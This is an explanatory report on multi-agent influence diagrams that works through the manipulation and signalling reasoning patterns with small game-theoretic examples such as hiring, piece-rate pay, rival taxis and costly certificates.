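# Manipulation and signalling patterns in influence diagrams

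## How an influence diagram represents a game

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, in which several agents make choices and each agent's payoff may depend on what the others choose. The nodes stand for decisions, chance events and payoffs, and the arrows show which of these depend on which. Certain sets of paths through the graph correspond to reasons an agent can have for preferring one action to another. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, called them reasoning patterns and described four. Direct effect concerns how an action affects the agent's own payoff without going through anyone else's choice. The other three, manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying, concern how the action affects another agent's choice.

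Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the mid-1970s, before the manipulation and signalling patterns were described. The diagrams were meant for problems with a single decision-maker, and they are more compact than decision trees, which need new branches for every value of every variable. A diagram of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only four nodes: the rain, the forecast, the decision and the person's comfort. Arrows run from the rain to the forecast, from the forecast to the decision, and from both the rain and the decision to the person's comfort.

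Koller and Milch (2001) extended influence diagrams to games in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They traced the suggestion to 1986, but little had come of it since. A year earlier, in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller had found it somewhat surprising that hardly anyone used influence diagrams to model other agents. That paper left open how to solve the resulting games, and the 2001 paper supplied a method. Koller and Milch (2003) published a longer version under the same title in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

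### Nodes and arrows

A MAID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that arrows connect its nodes and no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. The parents of a node X are the nodes with arrows into X, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from X by following the arrows. There are three types of node.

- A chance node, drawn as an oval, stands for an event that no agent chooses. It comes with a table that gives the probability of each outcome for each combination of values of its parents.
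- A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, belongs to one agent, who picks its value.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, also belongs to one agent. Its value is a number that the values of its parents fix completely. An agent with several utility nodes adds them up, and no arrow ever leaves a utility node.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents dependence, as in any probabilistic graph. An arrow into a decision node is an information arc, which means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's tail when it decides. If the agent does not know a node's value, there is no arc from that node to the decision.

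Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use a hiring game that is small enough to draw in words. A worker is by nature either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, which is harder going for a lazy person. A company (in their telling, an algorithm acting for it) then sees whether the applicant has a degree and decides whether to offer a job. It wants hard-working people and cannot observe temperament. Call the worker agent A and the company agent B. The graph has a chance node Temperament, the decision nodes Study (A's) and Hire (B's), and the utility nodes U_A and U_B. Seven arrows join them:

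- Temperament → Study, an information arc: the worker knows their own temperament.
- Study → Hire, the other information arc: the company sees whether there is a degree.
- Temperament → U_A: what university costs the worker depends on temperament.
- Study → U_A: only those who go bear that cost.
- Hire → U_A: the worker wants the job.
- Temperament → U_B: the company gains from a hard worker and loses from a lazy one.
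- Hire → U_B: it gains or loses only if it hires.

Two missing arrows matter as much as the seven in the diagram. No arrow runs from Temperament to Hire, because the company cannot observe the applicant's temperament, and none runs from Study to U_B, because a degree in itself is worth nothing to this company. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree, with a branch for every sequence of moves and the payoffs at the tips. Hammond and colleagues point out that a reader of the tree would have to compare those payoffs to work out that the company is indifferent to degrees, whereas the MAID shows this directly. The tree also needs four nodes to represent the company's one decision.

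The saving is much larger for larger games. Koller and Milch describe a road running through undeveloped land, where each owner of a plot decides what to build after seeing only the two plots immediately to the north. Each decision node has at most three parents, so the MAID grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially. With three kinds of building and four owners, the tree has 6,561 tips. With 34 owners, it would have 3 to the power 68. Koller and Milch found an equilibrium for the 34-owner game in an hour and 21 minutes by splitting the graph into parts that they could solve in turn.

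Koller and Milch concede that a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the game tree when the available moves depend heavily on what happened before. Hammond and colleagues say that a MAID never needs more space than the tree if its probabilities are stored in a branching format instead of full tables, though they grant that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

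A decision rule specifies how an agent acts at one decision node, which the graph alone leaves open. For each combination of values of the node's parents, the rule gives a probability for each available action. "Study if hard-working, otherwise don't" is a decision rule for Study, and so is "toss a coin whatever your temperament". An agent's strategy consists of one decision rule for each of its decisions, and a strategy profile, written σ, consists of one strategy for each agent.

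A decision rule has exactly the same form as the probability table of a chance node. Once a profile is given, one can therefore treat every decision as a chance event, and the game turns into an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph of random variables with no choices left in it. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product with one factor for each node:

P^σ(everything) = ∏ Pr(c | parents of c) × ∏ σ(d | parents of d) × ∏ 1(u = value fixed by parents of u)

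The first product runs over the chance nodes, the second over the decisions. The third runs over the utility nodes, and each of its factors is 1 if the payoff is the one that the parents dictate and 0 otherwise. In the hiring game this comes down to

P(t, s, h) = Pr(t) × σ_A(s | t) × σ_B(h | s)

where t is the temperament, s the choice about university and h the hiring decision.

An agent's expected utility is the average of its payoff under this distribution. For each of A's utility nodes U, one multiplies each possible value u by its probability and sums:

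EU^σ(A) = Σ_U Σ_u u × P^σ(U = u)

Suppose, for example, that 40% of workers are hard-working. The job adds 10 to any worker's utility, and university subtracts 4 from a hard worker's and 12 from a lazy one's. The company gains 5 from hiring a hard worker, loses 5 from hiring a lazy one and gets 0 if it hires nobody. In the profile where workers study exactly if they are hard-working and the company hires exactly those with degrees, only two outcomes have positive probability. With probability 0.4, a hard worker studies and gets the job, so the worker gets 10 − 4 = 6 and the company gets 5. With probability 0.6, a lazy worker doesn't study and isn't hired, so both get 0. The worker's expected utility is therefore 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the company's is 0.4 × 5 = 2.

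Is this a stable way to behave? The usual test is Nash equilibrium, a profile from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. In symbols, writing σ_−A for the strategies of everyone except A,

EU(σ_A, σ_−A) ≥ EU(σ′_A, σ_−A) for every alternative strategy σ′_A,

and likewise for every other agent. The profile above passes. A hard worker who skipped university would lose the job and fall from 6 to 0. A lazy worker who enrolled would pay 12 for something worth 10. If the company hired applicants without degrees it would lose 5 on each, and if it rejected graduates it would give up 5 on each.

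There is another equilibrium, in which nobody studies and the company rejects everyone, whatever they show. A worker who studied would pay for a degree that brings no job. A company that started hiring people without degrees would expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 from each. Promising to hire graduates wouldn't change its payoff, since there are none. Both agents get 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

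Koller and Milch show how to convert any MAID into a game tree with the same payoffs for every strategy profile. Hammond and colleagues prove that conversion in either direction preserves Nash equilibria.

The inequality shows that a hard worker does well to study under the first profile, but it doesn't explain why, or what differs in the second. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2008) complain that game-solving algorithms in general usually fail to explain how the various equilibria come about or how plausible they are. The reasoning patterns are an attempt to recover this explanation from the diagram's arrows.

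### Paths, and what blocks them

A path is any chain of nodes joined by arrows, and it may follow each arrow in either direction. It can run against an arrow because an effect can carry information about its cause. For example, someone who sees smoke learns about the fire that produced it.

A directed path follows every arrow forward, from cause towards effect. It is decision-free if no decision node lies between its ends. Koller and Milch's introductory example has directed paths of both kinds. Alice wants an ocean view from the patio she may build, and she considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it is in the way. Poison may make the tree sick, and a sick tree may die over the winter. Bob cannot tell whether anyone has poisoned the tree, but he can see that it looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who lowers the chance that it dies. The directed path poison → sickness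 → death → Alice's view is decision-free. The directed path poison → sickness → Bob's call to the doctor → death → Alice's view is not, because it passes through Bob's decision.

Other paths include some backward steps. A back-door path begins with an arrow that points into its first node, such as Study ← Temperament → U_B in the hiring game. Going to university doesn't change anyone's temperament, but if hard workers study and lazy ones don't, a degree is evidence of temperament, which matters to the company.

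A front-door path begins with an arrow that leaves its first node. The front-door paths that matter here later reach a node where two arrows converge. Suppose a seller decides whether to let a surveyor into a house. The survey report depends on that decision and on whether the walls are damp, and damp lowers the house's value to a buyer. The path is Admit surveyor → Report ← Damp → Buyer's payoff, and the arrows converge at the report.

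Whether such paths carry information depends on what somebody already knows, and converging arrows behave in the opposite way to all the others. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a probability of 1 in 10. Before anyone tries the ignition, reading the fuel gauge gives no information about the battery. Once the car fails to start, the probability of a dead battery rises from 10% to about 53% (0.1 divided by 0.19, the chance of at least one fault). If the gauge then shows an empty tank, that explains the failure, and the probability of a dead battery returns to 10%. If it shows a full tank, the battery must be dead. The two faults are still causally separate, but anyone who has observed their common effect can reason from one to the other. A colleague who has only indirect evidence of the effect, such as the driver being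 late for work, can reason in the same way with less certainty.

The general rule, known as d-separation, covers both cases. Let W be the set of nodes whose values somebody has observed. W blocks a path if either of these holds somewhere along it:

- at some node the arrows do not converge, and that node is in W;
- at some node the arrows do converge, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in W.

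If W blocks every path between two nodes, then given W, neither node carries information about the other. The wording follows a proof in Antos and Pfeffer (2008), *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*. Hammond and colleagues state the second condition less precisely. Read literally, their version keeps the path blocked until the converging node and all its descendants are observed, which is too strict.

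In a game, the rule implies that an agent who sees another agent's decision may still need to consider that agent's strategy. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which agent A looks at a card and decides whether to bet. Agent B sees the bet, but not the card, and decides whether to bet too. Both payoffs depend on the card and the two bets. A's decision rule and the card are independent causes of A's bet, just like the battery and the tank, so once B observes the bet, what B believes about the card depends on what B believes about A's decision rule. If A bets only on high cards, B can infer from a bet that the card is high, but B can't infer this if A always bets. The company in the hiring game is in the same position when it observes a degree.

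### When an agent cares which action it takes

Pfeffer and Gal asked what has to hold in the graph for an agent to care about its decision at all. The question needs a precise notion of caring, which Antos and Pfeffer give as the definition of a motivated decision. A decision node D of agent A is motivated if there is some combination q of values of its parents, and some pair of actions d₁ and d₂, for which

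EU(A | q, d₁, σ_−A) ≠ EU(A | q, d₂, σ_−A)

In words, A's decision is motivated if A could have information under which two of its options differ in expected utility. Otherwise, A could always choose at random and lose nothing. These expected utilities depend on the other agents' strategies, so a decision can be motivated against some opponents but not others, and Pfeffer and Gal's answer depends on which strategies the others are allowed to play.

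Direct effect is the simplest way for a decision to matter. It holds for a decision D of agent A if there is a directed, decision-free path from D to one of A's own utility nodes. Alice's decision to poison the tree has a direct effect because it influences her view through only two chance nodes, the tree's sickness and its death. The path through Bob's decision to call a tree doctor does not count. Antos and Pfeffer's informal description rules out only paths through *another agent's* decision, but the test in their algorithm also excludes paths through A's own later decisions. This report uses the stricter test.

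Checking for direct effect requires only the arrows, not the payoffs or probabilities. One follows the arrows forward from D, stopping at any other decision node, and sees whether they lead to a utility node that belongs to A. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, stress that an analyst can apply the patterns without knowing the exact utility function. But an arrow shows only that a payoff may depend on an action. If university cost every worker nothing, the diagram could still have an arrow from Study to U_A even though studying made no difference to the payoff there. When one of the four patterns holds, Pfeffer and Gal guarantee only that the agent cares about its choice for *some* payoffs and probabilities.

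Both decisions in the hiring game have a direct effect, Study through Study → U_A and Hire through Hire → U_B. The direct effect fully explains the company's decision, since it hires people for what they will be worth to it. A worker needs another reason to study, because the direct effect of studying is a loss of 4 for a hard worker and 12 for a lazy one. In the first equilibrium, a hard worker still gains 6 by studying, because it leads to a job worth 10, which outweighs the direct loss of 4. This benefit comes through the path Study → Hire → U_A, which includes the company's decision. The same path is in the graph in the gloomy equilibrium, but there the company ignores degrees, so studying brings only the direct loss.

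A can choose an action largely because of how B will respond, and the remaining three patterns describe ways this happens. In manipulation, A changes B's payoffs in a way that B observes, so that B chooses what suits A. The technical term does not imply deceit or harm. In signalling, A knows something that matters to B and chooses an action from which B will infer it. In revealing-denying, A controls how well B can learn a fact that A need not know. The worker's case is signalling, because a degree strongly affects the company's beliefs without changing its payoff. Pfeffer and Gal argue that, under a restriction on the strategies agents play, these three patterns and direct effect cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision.

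Antos and Pfeffer call a decision effective if it takes part in at least one of the four patterns. They call a path effective if every decision node on it, except perhaps the first, is effective. The back-door and front-door paths in the formal patterns must all be effective, because influence through B's decision has no effect if B has no reason to prefer one action to another. The definitions are somewhat circular, since an effective decision is defined by the patterns and three of the patterns refer to effective paths. Direct effect is the exception because its path contains no decision after the first, so one can establish it without knowing whether any other decision in the game is effective.

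## Manipulation: changing what another agent has reason to do

Piece-rate pay is a simple example of manipulation, since it gives one agent reason to do what suits another. A principal (agent A) hires a worker (agent B) to do a task and offers a rate r of 1 or 3 per unit of output. The worker sees the rate and chooses effort e of 0 or 1. Effort costs the worker 2 and produces one unit of output, worth 5 to the principal. The worker gets re − 2e and the principal gets (5 − r)e.

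At a rate of 1, the worker would get 1 − 2 = −1 from making the effort, so the worker makes no effort and both get 0. At a rate of 3, the worker gets 3 − 2 = 1 from making the effort, so the worker makes it and the principal gets 5 − 3 = 2. A principal who foresees these responses offers 3.

If the worker were going to make the effort anyway, paying a rate of 3 instead of 1 would only cut the principal's payoff from 4 to 2. This loss is the direct effect of the decision, and the principal accepts it because the higher rate changes what the worker does.

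In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, Antos and Pfeffer describe manipulation more narrowly, as a case where A cannot influence its own utility directly and has to work through B. That would exclude this principal, who pays the rate. But their longer paper, *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, uses a test without this exclusion and counts a principal's price offer as both direct effect and manipulation. The broader reading makes more sense, since most offers require whoever makes them to give something up.

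### The three paths

The diagram has two decision nodes, Rate and Effort, and two utility nodes, U_A and U_B. Rate → Effort is an information arc, and each decision also has an arrow to each utility node. Antos and Pfeffer wrote their test to follow Pfeffer and Gal's formal definition. For a decision D of agent A and a decision D′ of agent B, it looks for:

- a directed, decision-free path from D to D′, through which B learns something about what A did (here Rate → Effort);
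- a directed effective path from D′ to one of A's utility nodes, which gives A a stake in what B does (here Effort → U_A);
- a directed effective path from D to one of B's utility nodes that does not pass through D′, through which A changes what B's options are worth (here Rate → U_B).

B doesn't have to see A's action, because the path from D to D′ may run through chance nodes. When Alice poisons Bob's tree, for instance, Bob sees only that the tree looks sick. But the path must avoid other decisions, because another agent may have its own reasons for what it passes on. Suppose the worker hears about the rate only from a foreman, who wants output whatever it costs the principal. The foreman would report a rate of 3 in either case, so the worker would learn nothing from the report and the principal would have no reason to pay more than 1.

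The path from B's decision to A's payoff may include further decisions, as long as they are effective. A manufacturer might pay shopkeepers a bonus on each sale so that they display its product near the door. The display benefits the manufacturer only through customers' decisions to buy. Customers care what they buy, so their decisions are effective.

The path from A's decision to B's payoff must avoid B's own decision. Without that requirement, the condition would add almost nothing, because any action that B observes has a path to B's payoff through B's choice, provided the choice affects that payoff. In the hiring game, Study reaches U_B only through Hire (Study → Hire → U_B), so the worker does not manipulate the company by studying. The worker would do so if a degree also affected the company's payoff directly, for example because clients pay more for graduates' work.

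Alice's plan has all three paths, assuming that Bob values his tree. He sees the sickness, his call to the tree doctor affects Alice's view, and the poison endangers something he wants to keep. But his response works against her. The sicker the tree looks, the more reason he has to call the doctor, so manipulation gives Alice a reason not to use the poison. In the informal description of manipulation, B does what A wants. The graphical test is looser, since it shows only that A may be able to change B's choice and that B's choice may matter to A.

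Read literally, the test also doesn't require A and B to be different agents, so someone who buys a year's gym membership to make later visits cheaper would count as manipulating themselves. Antos and Pfeffer's informal definition rules this out by requiring another agent.

### Taking the paths away

Suppose the worker cannot see the rate, so the arrow Rate → Effort is missing. If the worker were sure to make an effort, the principal would get 4 at a rate of 1 and only 2 at a rate of 3, and so would choose 1. The worker expects this and makes no effort, so both get 0. Compared with the original game, the principal is worse off by 2 and the worker by 1. There are also equilibria in which the worker makes no effort and the principal sometimes chooses 3, which loses the principal nothing because there is no output to pay for. But if the principal chose 3 more than half the time, effort would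 be worthwhile, and the principal would then want to go back to 1. A promise to pay 3 wouldn't help unless it were binding.

Suppose the worker can see the rate again, but an administrator on a fixed salary sets it. The worker still makes the effort at a rate of 3 and not at 1, so the administrator can influence the worker. But the administrator has no reason to, because there is no path from Effort to U_A and so the administrator's payoff is the same either way.

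There is no path from Rate to U_B if the principal pays an agency that passes on a fixed 1 per unit regardless of how much it receives. The worker can still see what the principal pays, and the principal still wants the output. But effort now gives the worker −1 at either rate, so the worker has no reason to respond to the rate and the principal has no reason to pay 3.

If the agency passed on exactly 2, the worker would be indifferent and could choose to make the effort only when the principal paid 3. The principal would then pay 3. Pfeffer and Gal exclude strategies like this, in which B responds to something that makes no difference to B.

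B's decision must also matter to B, and the three paths don't guarantee this. Suppose the worker gets a flat wage and doesn't mind effort. The worker sees the wage, the wage affects the worker's payoff, and the principal wants effort, so all three paths are present. But the worker has no reason to choose one level of effort over the other. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm finds that Effort takes part in no pattern, replaces it with a random choice and deletes the arrows into it. This removes Rate → Effort, so on the next pass the principal's decision no longer passes the test for manipulation.

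### What the numbers decide

A game with a flat wage has the same arrows as the piece-rate game. The principal pays a wage w of 1 or 3 whatever the worker does, and effort again lowers the worker's payoff by 2. The worker gets w − 2e and the principal gets 5e − w. The worker prefers the higher wage but never makes an effort at either wage, because effort lowers the payoff without raising the wage. The principal therefore has no reason to pay more than 1.

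B's choice depends on the *difference* in payoff between its options. With a piece rate, the worker gains r − 2 by making the effort, which is −1 at the lower rate and 1 at the higher. With a flat wage, the worker gains (w − 2) − w = −2, whatever w is. More generally, if B's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on A's action and another that depends only on B's, A can raise or lower B's payoff but cannot change which option B prefers.

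Even when the two actions do interact, A has to change B's payoffs enough to alter B's choice. Rates of 3 and 4 both make effort worthwhile, so the choice between them doesn't affect what the worker does:

| What the principal chooses | Worker's gain from effort at the lower figure | Gain at the higher figure | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of 1 or 3 | −1 | 1 | Makes the effort only at 3 |
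| Piece rate of 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 | Makes the effort at both |
| Flat wage of 1 or 3 | −2 | −2 | Never makes the effort |

The diagram is the same in all three rows. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for analysing influence diagrams, explains that a graphical criterion shows which properties a model with a given graph *can* have. Pfeffer and Gal's guarantee about when an agent cares is this kind of claim. The inference is much stronger when the graph rules a property out. If the worker cannot learn the rate, no choice of payoffs will make the worker's effort depend on it.

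Antos and Pfeffer work from the graph alone because it keeps the analysis simple and fast. They acknowledge that this is a limitation, since a closer look at the numbers could rule out patterns that the graph permits.

B may even respond fully to A without giving A a reason to prefer one action. In matching pennies, A and B each show one side of a coin. B wins if the sides match, and A wins if they differ. Suppose B sees A's coin before choosing. All three paths are present, and if B plays well, A's choice completely determines B's. But A then loses whichever side it shows, so its decision isn't motivated.

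The graph also doesn't measure how much a pattern is worth. Antos and Pfeffer say that their algorithm cannot do this, and they leave the decision-maker to judge the patterns' relative importance. There may be no single right measure. In the piece-rate game, raising the rate from 1 to 3 raises the principal's payoff from 0 to 2, but the amount manipulation contributes through the worker's effort depends on whether we count the effort or the higher rate first. If we count the effort first, it adds 4, and the higher rate then costs 2. If we count the rate first, raising it costs nothing because there is no output yet, and the effort then adds 2.

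### Moving first

Game theorists call a game in which one agent commits to an action and another responds after seeing it a leader-follower game. They also call it a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competition between firms in this way in 1934. The piece-rate game is an example, with the principal as leader. If b*(a) is B's best response to A's action a, the leader chooses a to maximise

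U_A(a, b*(a))

When both actions are quantities that can vary smoothly, one can separate the effect of a small increase in a into two parts:

dU_A/da = ∂U_A/∂a + (∂U_A/∂b) × (db*/da)

The term ∂U_A/∂a is the direct effect, which is what A would gain or lose if B's action stayed the same. The product represents manipulation, and multiplies how much B's action affects A's utility by how much B's action changes in response to A's. The product is zero if B's action does not affect A's utility, if B cannot see what A did, or if A's action does not change how B's options compare.

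Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A chooses its output a first, and B sees it before choosing b. B's profit is b(12 − a − b), which is highest at b = (12 − a)/2. Given this response, A does best to produce 6. B then produces 3, the price is 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. If B's output stayed at 3, a small increase in A's output would reduce A's profit at a rate of 3. But B would cut its output by half as much as A's increase, which would raise the price of A's 6 units and add to A's profit at a rate of 6 × ½ = 3. The direct effect and the manipulation cancel, so A has no reason to produce more or less.

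If neither firm could see the other's output, each would produce 4 and earn 16. A gains by leading only because its output is visible and final. Once B has settled on 3, A would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. If B expected A to go back on its choice, B would produce more, and A would lose its advantage. The principal has the same problem, since it is tempted to set a rate of 1 as soon as the worker's effort is certain. In both games, the leader benefits from being unable to change its action later. A MAID of either game builds in this commitment, because the information arc from the leader's decision to the follower's represents a choice that the leader has already made.

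Hammond and colleagues use Koller and Milch's concept of strategic reliance, which helps to describe who leads. One decision strategically relies on another if the best rule for making the first can depend on the rule used for the second. The principal's decision relies on the worker's, because the principal has to predict how the worker will respond to each rate. The worker's decision does not rely on the principal's, because a worker who sees a rate of 3 does not need to know how the principal chose it. In the hiring game, the reliance goes both ways, since the company cannot interpret a degree without knowing who tends to get one.

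Moving first does not guarantee a good result in every Nash equilibrium. In an example from Fox and colleagues, two self-driving taxis from rival companies choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has gone. If they go to different hotels, the one at the expensive hotel gets 5 and the one at the cheap hotel gets 3. Each gets 2 if both choose the expensive hotel and 1 if both choose the cheap one. Fox and colleagues use the game to compare kinds of equilibrium, but it also has the three paths of manipulation. If the first taxi takes the expensive hotel, the second does better at the cheap one, so the first gets 5.

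The game has three equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. In one of them, the second taxi would go to the expensive hotel whatever the first did, so the first goes to the cheap one and gets only 3. This equilibrium depends on a threat that the second taxi wouldn't want to carry out. If the first taxi went to the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get 2 by following it and 3 by going to the cheap one.

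The piece-rate game has a similar equilibrium, in which the worker would refuse to work at any rate and the principal offers 1. Refusing to work at a rate of 3 would leave the worker 1 worse off. Subgame perfect equilibrium, which Hammond and colleagues extended to MAIDs, excludes such equilibria by requiring sensible choices even in situations that never arise in equilibrium. It leaves one equilibrium in each game, and in both the leader's action has the expected effect.

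### Offers, threats and bribes

In manipulation, A can influence B only if B sees what A has done or some effect of it. The principal's offer is entirely open, and the worker is better off accepting it.

A bribe can have the same structure. Suppose a builder offers an inspector either 1 or 3 to pass a faulty wall. Passing it is worth 5 to the builder, and the inspector values the resulting risk of punishment at −2. The inspector refuses 1 and accepts 3, and the payoffs are the same as those of the principal and the worker. The bribe is wrong because it harms whoever relies on the wall, and adding that person's payoff to the diagram need not change the three paths between the builder and the inspector.

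An offer makes compliance more attractive, while a threat makes refusal less attractive. Suppose a debtor owes 2 and would rather not pay. The creditor can spend 1 to file a lawsuit that goes ahead automatically unless the debtor pays, and that would cost the debtor 3. The debtor would keep the money if there were no lawsuit, but pays once it is filed because losing 2 is better than losing 3. The creditor gains 2 − 1 = 1 by filing. Filing leaves the debtor 2 worse off, whereas the principal's offer leaves the worker 1 better off, so B can either gain or lose from manipulation.

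Merely threatening to sue changes neither party's payoffs. If suing would cost the creditor more than it brought in, the debtor can predict that the creditor won't sue. To make an empty threat effective, an agent has to do something beforehand that gives it a reason to carry the threat out.

The second taxi could do this by signing a contract, before the first taxi chooses, that fines it 4 for waiting anywhere but the expensive hotel. It would then go there even if the first taxi were already waiting, because it would get 2 there and 3 − 4 = −1 at the cheap hotel. If the first taxi sees the contract, it chooses the cheap hotel, where it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get at the expensive one. The second taxi then gets 5, instead of the 3 it would get without the contract.

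Signing the contract is a manipulation of the first taxi. The first taxi sees the contract, and its choice of hotel affects the second taxi's payoff. The contract affects the first taxi's payoff only through the second taxi's later choice of hotel. This path satisfies the definition because it avoids the first taxi's own decision and the second taxi's choice is effective.

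## Signalling: changing what another agent believes

A degree in the hiring game is a signal, since it affects the company's beliefs but not its payoff. Antos and Pfeffer point out in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* that A can use a signal to suggest whatever will make B do what A wants. The pattern therefore covers hiding a fact as well as revealing it. In the game they study, a worker who shares the employer's aims gains by showing this early, while a worker with different aims gains by avoiding moves that would reveal them.

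### What the graph must contain

The pattern involves a decision D of agent A, a decision D′ of agent B, and a fact C that lies behind D, in the sense that arrows lead from C to D. A may observe C itself or only a symptom of it. Call a path open if nothing blocks it. The graph must contain:

- a directed, decision-free path from D to D′, through which B observes A's action or some effect of it (in the hiring game, Study → Hire);
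- a directed effective path from D′ to one of A's utility nodes, which gives A a stake in what B does (Hire → U_A);
- an effective back-door path from D through C to one of B's utility nodes, open given B's other information, so that A's action can be evidence of something that B wants to know and doesn't know already (Study ← Temperament → U_B);
- an effective path from C to one of A's utility nodes that avoids D, open given A's other information, so that C can give A a reason to act differently (Temperament → U_A).

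Signalling shares its first two paths with manipulation. The two patterns differ in the path from A's action to B's payoff, which runs forward in manipulation but in signalling first runs backward, from the action to something that influenced it.

B's other information is everything B observes except A's action and its effects. If the company could observe temperament itself, this information would block the path from Study to U_B, and the company would learn nothing new from a degree. An aptitude test that gives only partial evidence of temperament leaves the path open, because the test result is not on the path.

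B's other information can also open a path. Suppose an employer reads a reference letter whose warmth depends on the applicant's ability and the referee's generosity. The applicant knows how generous the referee is, but doesn't know their own ability and hasn't seen the letter. The employer doesn't care about generosity itself, but after reading a warm letter would think less of the applicant on learning that the referee praises everybody. The path runs from the applicant's action back to generosity, forward to the letter, then through ability to the employer's payoff. The arrows converge at the letter, so the path is open only because the employer has read it. Generosity matters to the applicant too, since it affects the letter and so the chance of a job. The applicant may therefore have a reason to signal something about the referee.

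The pseudocode that Antos and Pfeffer printed for this test differs from the conditions above in two places. First, it starts the back-door path at C instead of at A's decision. A back-door path begins with an arrow into its first node, so a fact with no parents can never pass, and the printed test would miss the signalling in the hiring game, where Temperament has no parents. Second, the pseudocode lets the path from C to A's payoff run through A's own decision. The path C → D → D′ → U_A exists whenever A observes C, B observes A's action and A has a stake in B's response, so the requirement would exclude nothing. Both differences look like slips, since Antos and Pfeffer write that their procedures follow the definitions of Pfeffer and Gal, and their own examples include an agent signalling its hidden type, which usually has no parents.

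### Why the fact must matter to A

Signalling requires more than A knowing something useful to B and wanting to influence B, as a card game from Antos and Pfeffer shows. A sees a card, which is high, medium or low, and tells B its value, truthfully or not. B then guesses the card and wins $10 for a correct guess. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 if B guesses medium and $2 if B guesses low, whatever the card is. Their version has a third player, who isn't needed here.

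B hears the message, B's guess determines A's payoff, and B would like to know the card. But A wants B to guess high whatever the card is. If some message made B more likely to guess high, A would send it with every card, and B would learn nothing from it. So B has no reason to listen and A has no reason to tell the truth. (There are equilibria in which an indifferent A does give information, but Pfeffer and Gal's restriction on strategies excludes them.)

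Now suppose A gets $10 whenever B guesses correctly. The card then matters to A too, because the guess A wants B to make depends on it. A can tell the truth and B can believe it. Antos and Pfeffer say that signalled information is of interest to both agents. The agents need not want the same guess, though. If A won $10 whenever B guessed wrongly, the card would matter to A just as much, and the graph would be the same.

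A fact can be irrelevant to A's choice because of what else A knows. Suppose an employer's clients like people from certain schools, and richer families tend to send their children there. Applicants know their family's wealth and their school, and a course is less of a burden for richer applicants. An applicant's wealth gives them a reason to take the course or not, and their school gives them no further reason. Taking the course can still be evidence about the school, but only because it is evidence of wealth, so the applicant is signalling wealth.

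### A certificate that costs some people more than others

Michael Spence (1973) gave the standard analysis of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling*. The following example simplifies it and has the same graph as the hiring game, with ability in place of temperament and a certificate in place of a degree. An applicant (agent A) is able with probability 0.4 and knows whether they are able. A certificate costs an able applicant 1 and any other applicant 3, perhaps because they need longer to pass. A job is worth 2 to both types of applicant. The employer (agent B) sees only whether the applicant has the certificate. The employer gains 1 from hiring an able applicant, loses 1 from hiring any other, and gets 0 from hiring nobody.

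If the employer thinks that an applicant is able with probability p, hiring brings an expected

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so the employer hires if p is above one half. Without further evidence p is 0.4, hiring would lose 0.2 on average, and nobody gets a job.

Suppose that able applicants buy the certificate with probability x and others with probability y. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(able | certificate) = 0.4x / (0.4x + 0.6y)

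If only the able buy the certificate, x is 1 and y is 0, so someone with a certificate is able with probability 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and someone without one is able with probability 0. The employer's best response is to hire everybody who has the certificate and nobody else.

Given this response, an able applicant who buys the certificate gets 2 − 1 = 1, more than the 0 from not buying. An applicant who isn't able would get 2 − 3 = −1 and so doesn't buy. Each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's, and the employer's belief is correct. The applicant and the employer each get 0.4 on average, whereas both would get 0 without the certificate.

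The certificate works because it costs able applicants less than the job is worth and costs everyone else more. The cost has to differ between the two groups. If the certificate cost everybody 1, everybody would buy it to get a job worth 2. Employers would then stop hiring certificate-holders, because they would find that only 40% of them were able.

Ability must affect how much A gains from one action compared with another, and an arrow from Ability to U_A doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the certificate costs everybody 1 and able applicants have a private income of 5. Ability still affects the applicant's payoff, so the graph is unchanged, but able applicants get the 5 whether or not they buy the certificate. For the same reason, a flat wage doesn't manipulate a worker.

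Antos and Pfeffer measure signalling as the extra utility that A gets by causing B to update its probabilities for C. In this example, the certificate raises the employer's probability that the applicant is able from 0.4 to 1, which brings the applicant a job worth 2. The certificate's direct effect lowers utility by 1 for able applicants and by 3 for others, so the gain from signalling outweighs it only for able applicants.

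The measure depends on which belief is used as the baseline. Suppose 60% of applicants are able. An employer with no further evidence would now hire everybody, for an average gain of 0.2. The certificate then gains the applicant nothing compared with leaving the employer's belief at 60%. But if only the able buy certificates, the employer takes the lack of one as proof that an applicant is not able, so an able applicant who doesn't buy one loses the job.

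Certificates can therefore leave able applicants worse off. If 60% of applicants are able and there are no certificates, every applicant gets a job and a payoff of 2. If all the able applicants buy certificates, they each get 1 and the others get 0. The employer's average gain rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but the applicants' average payoff falls from 2 to 0.6. An able applicant can't do better by being the only one to skip the certificate, because the employer would assume they weren't able.

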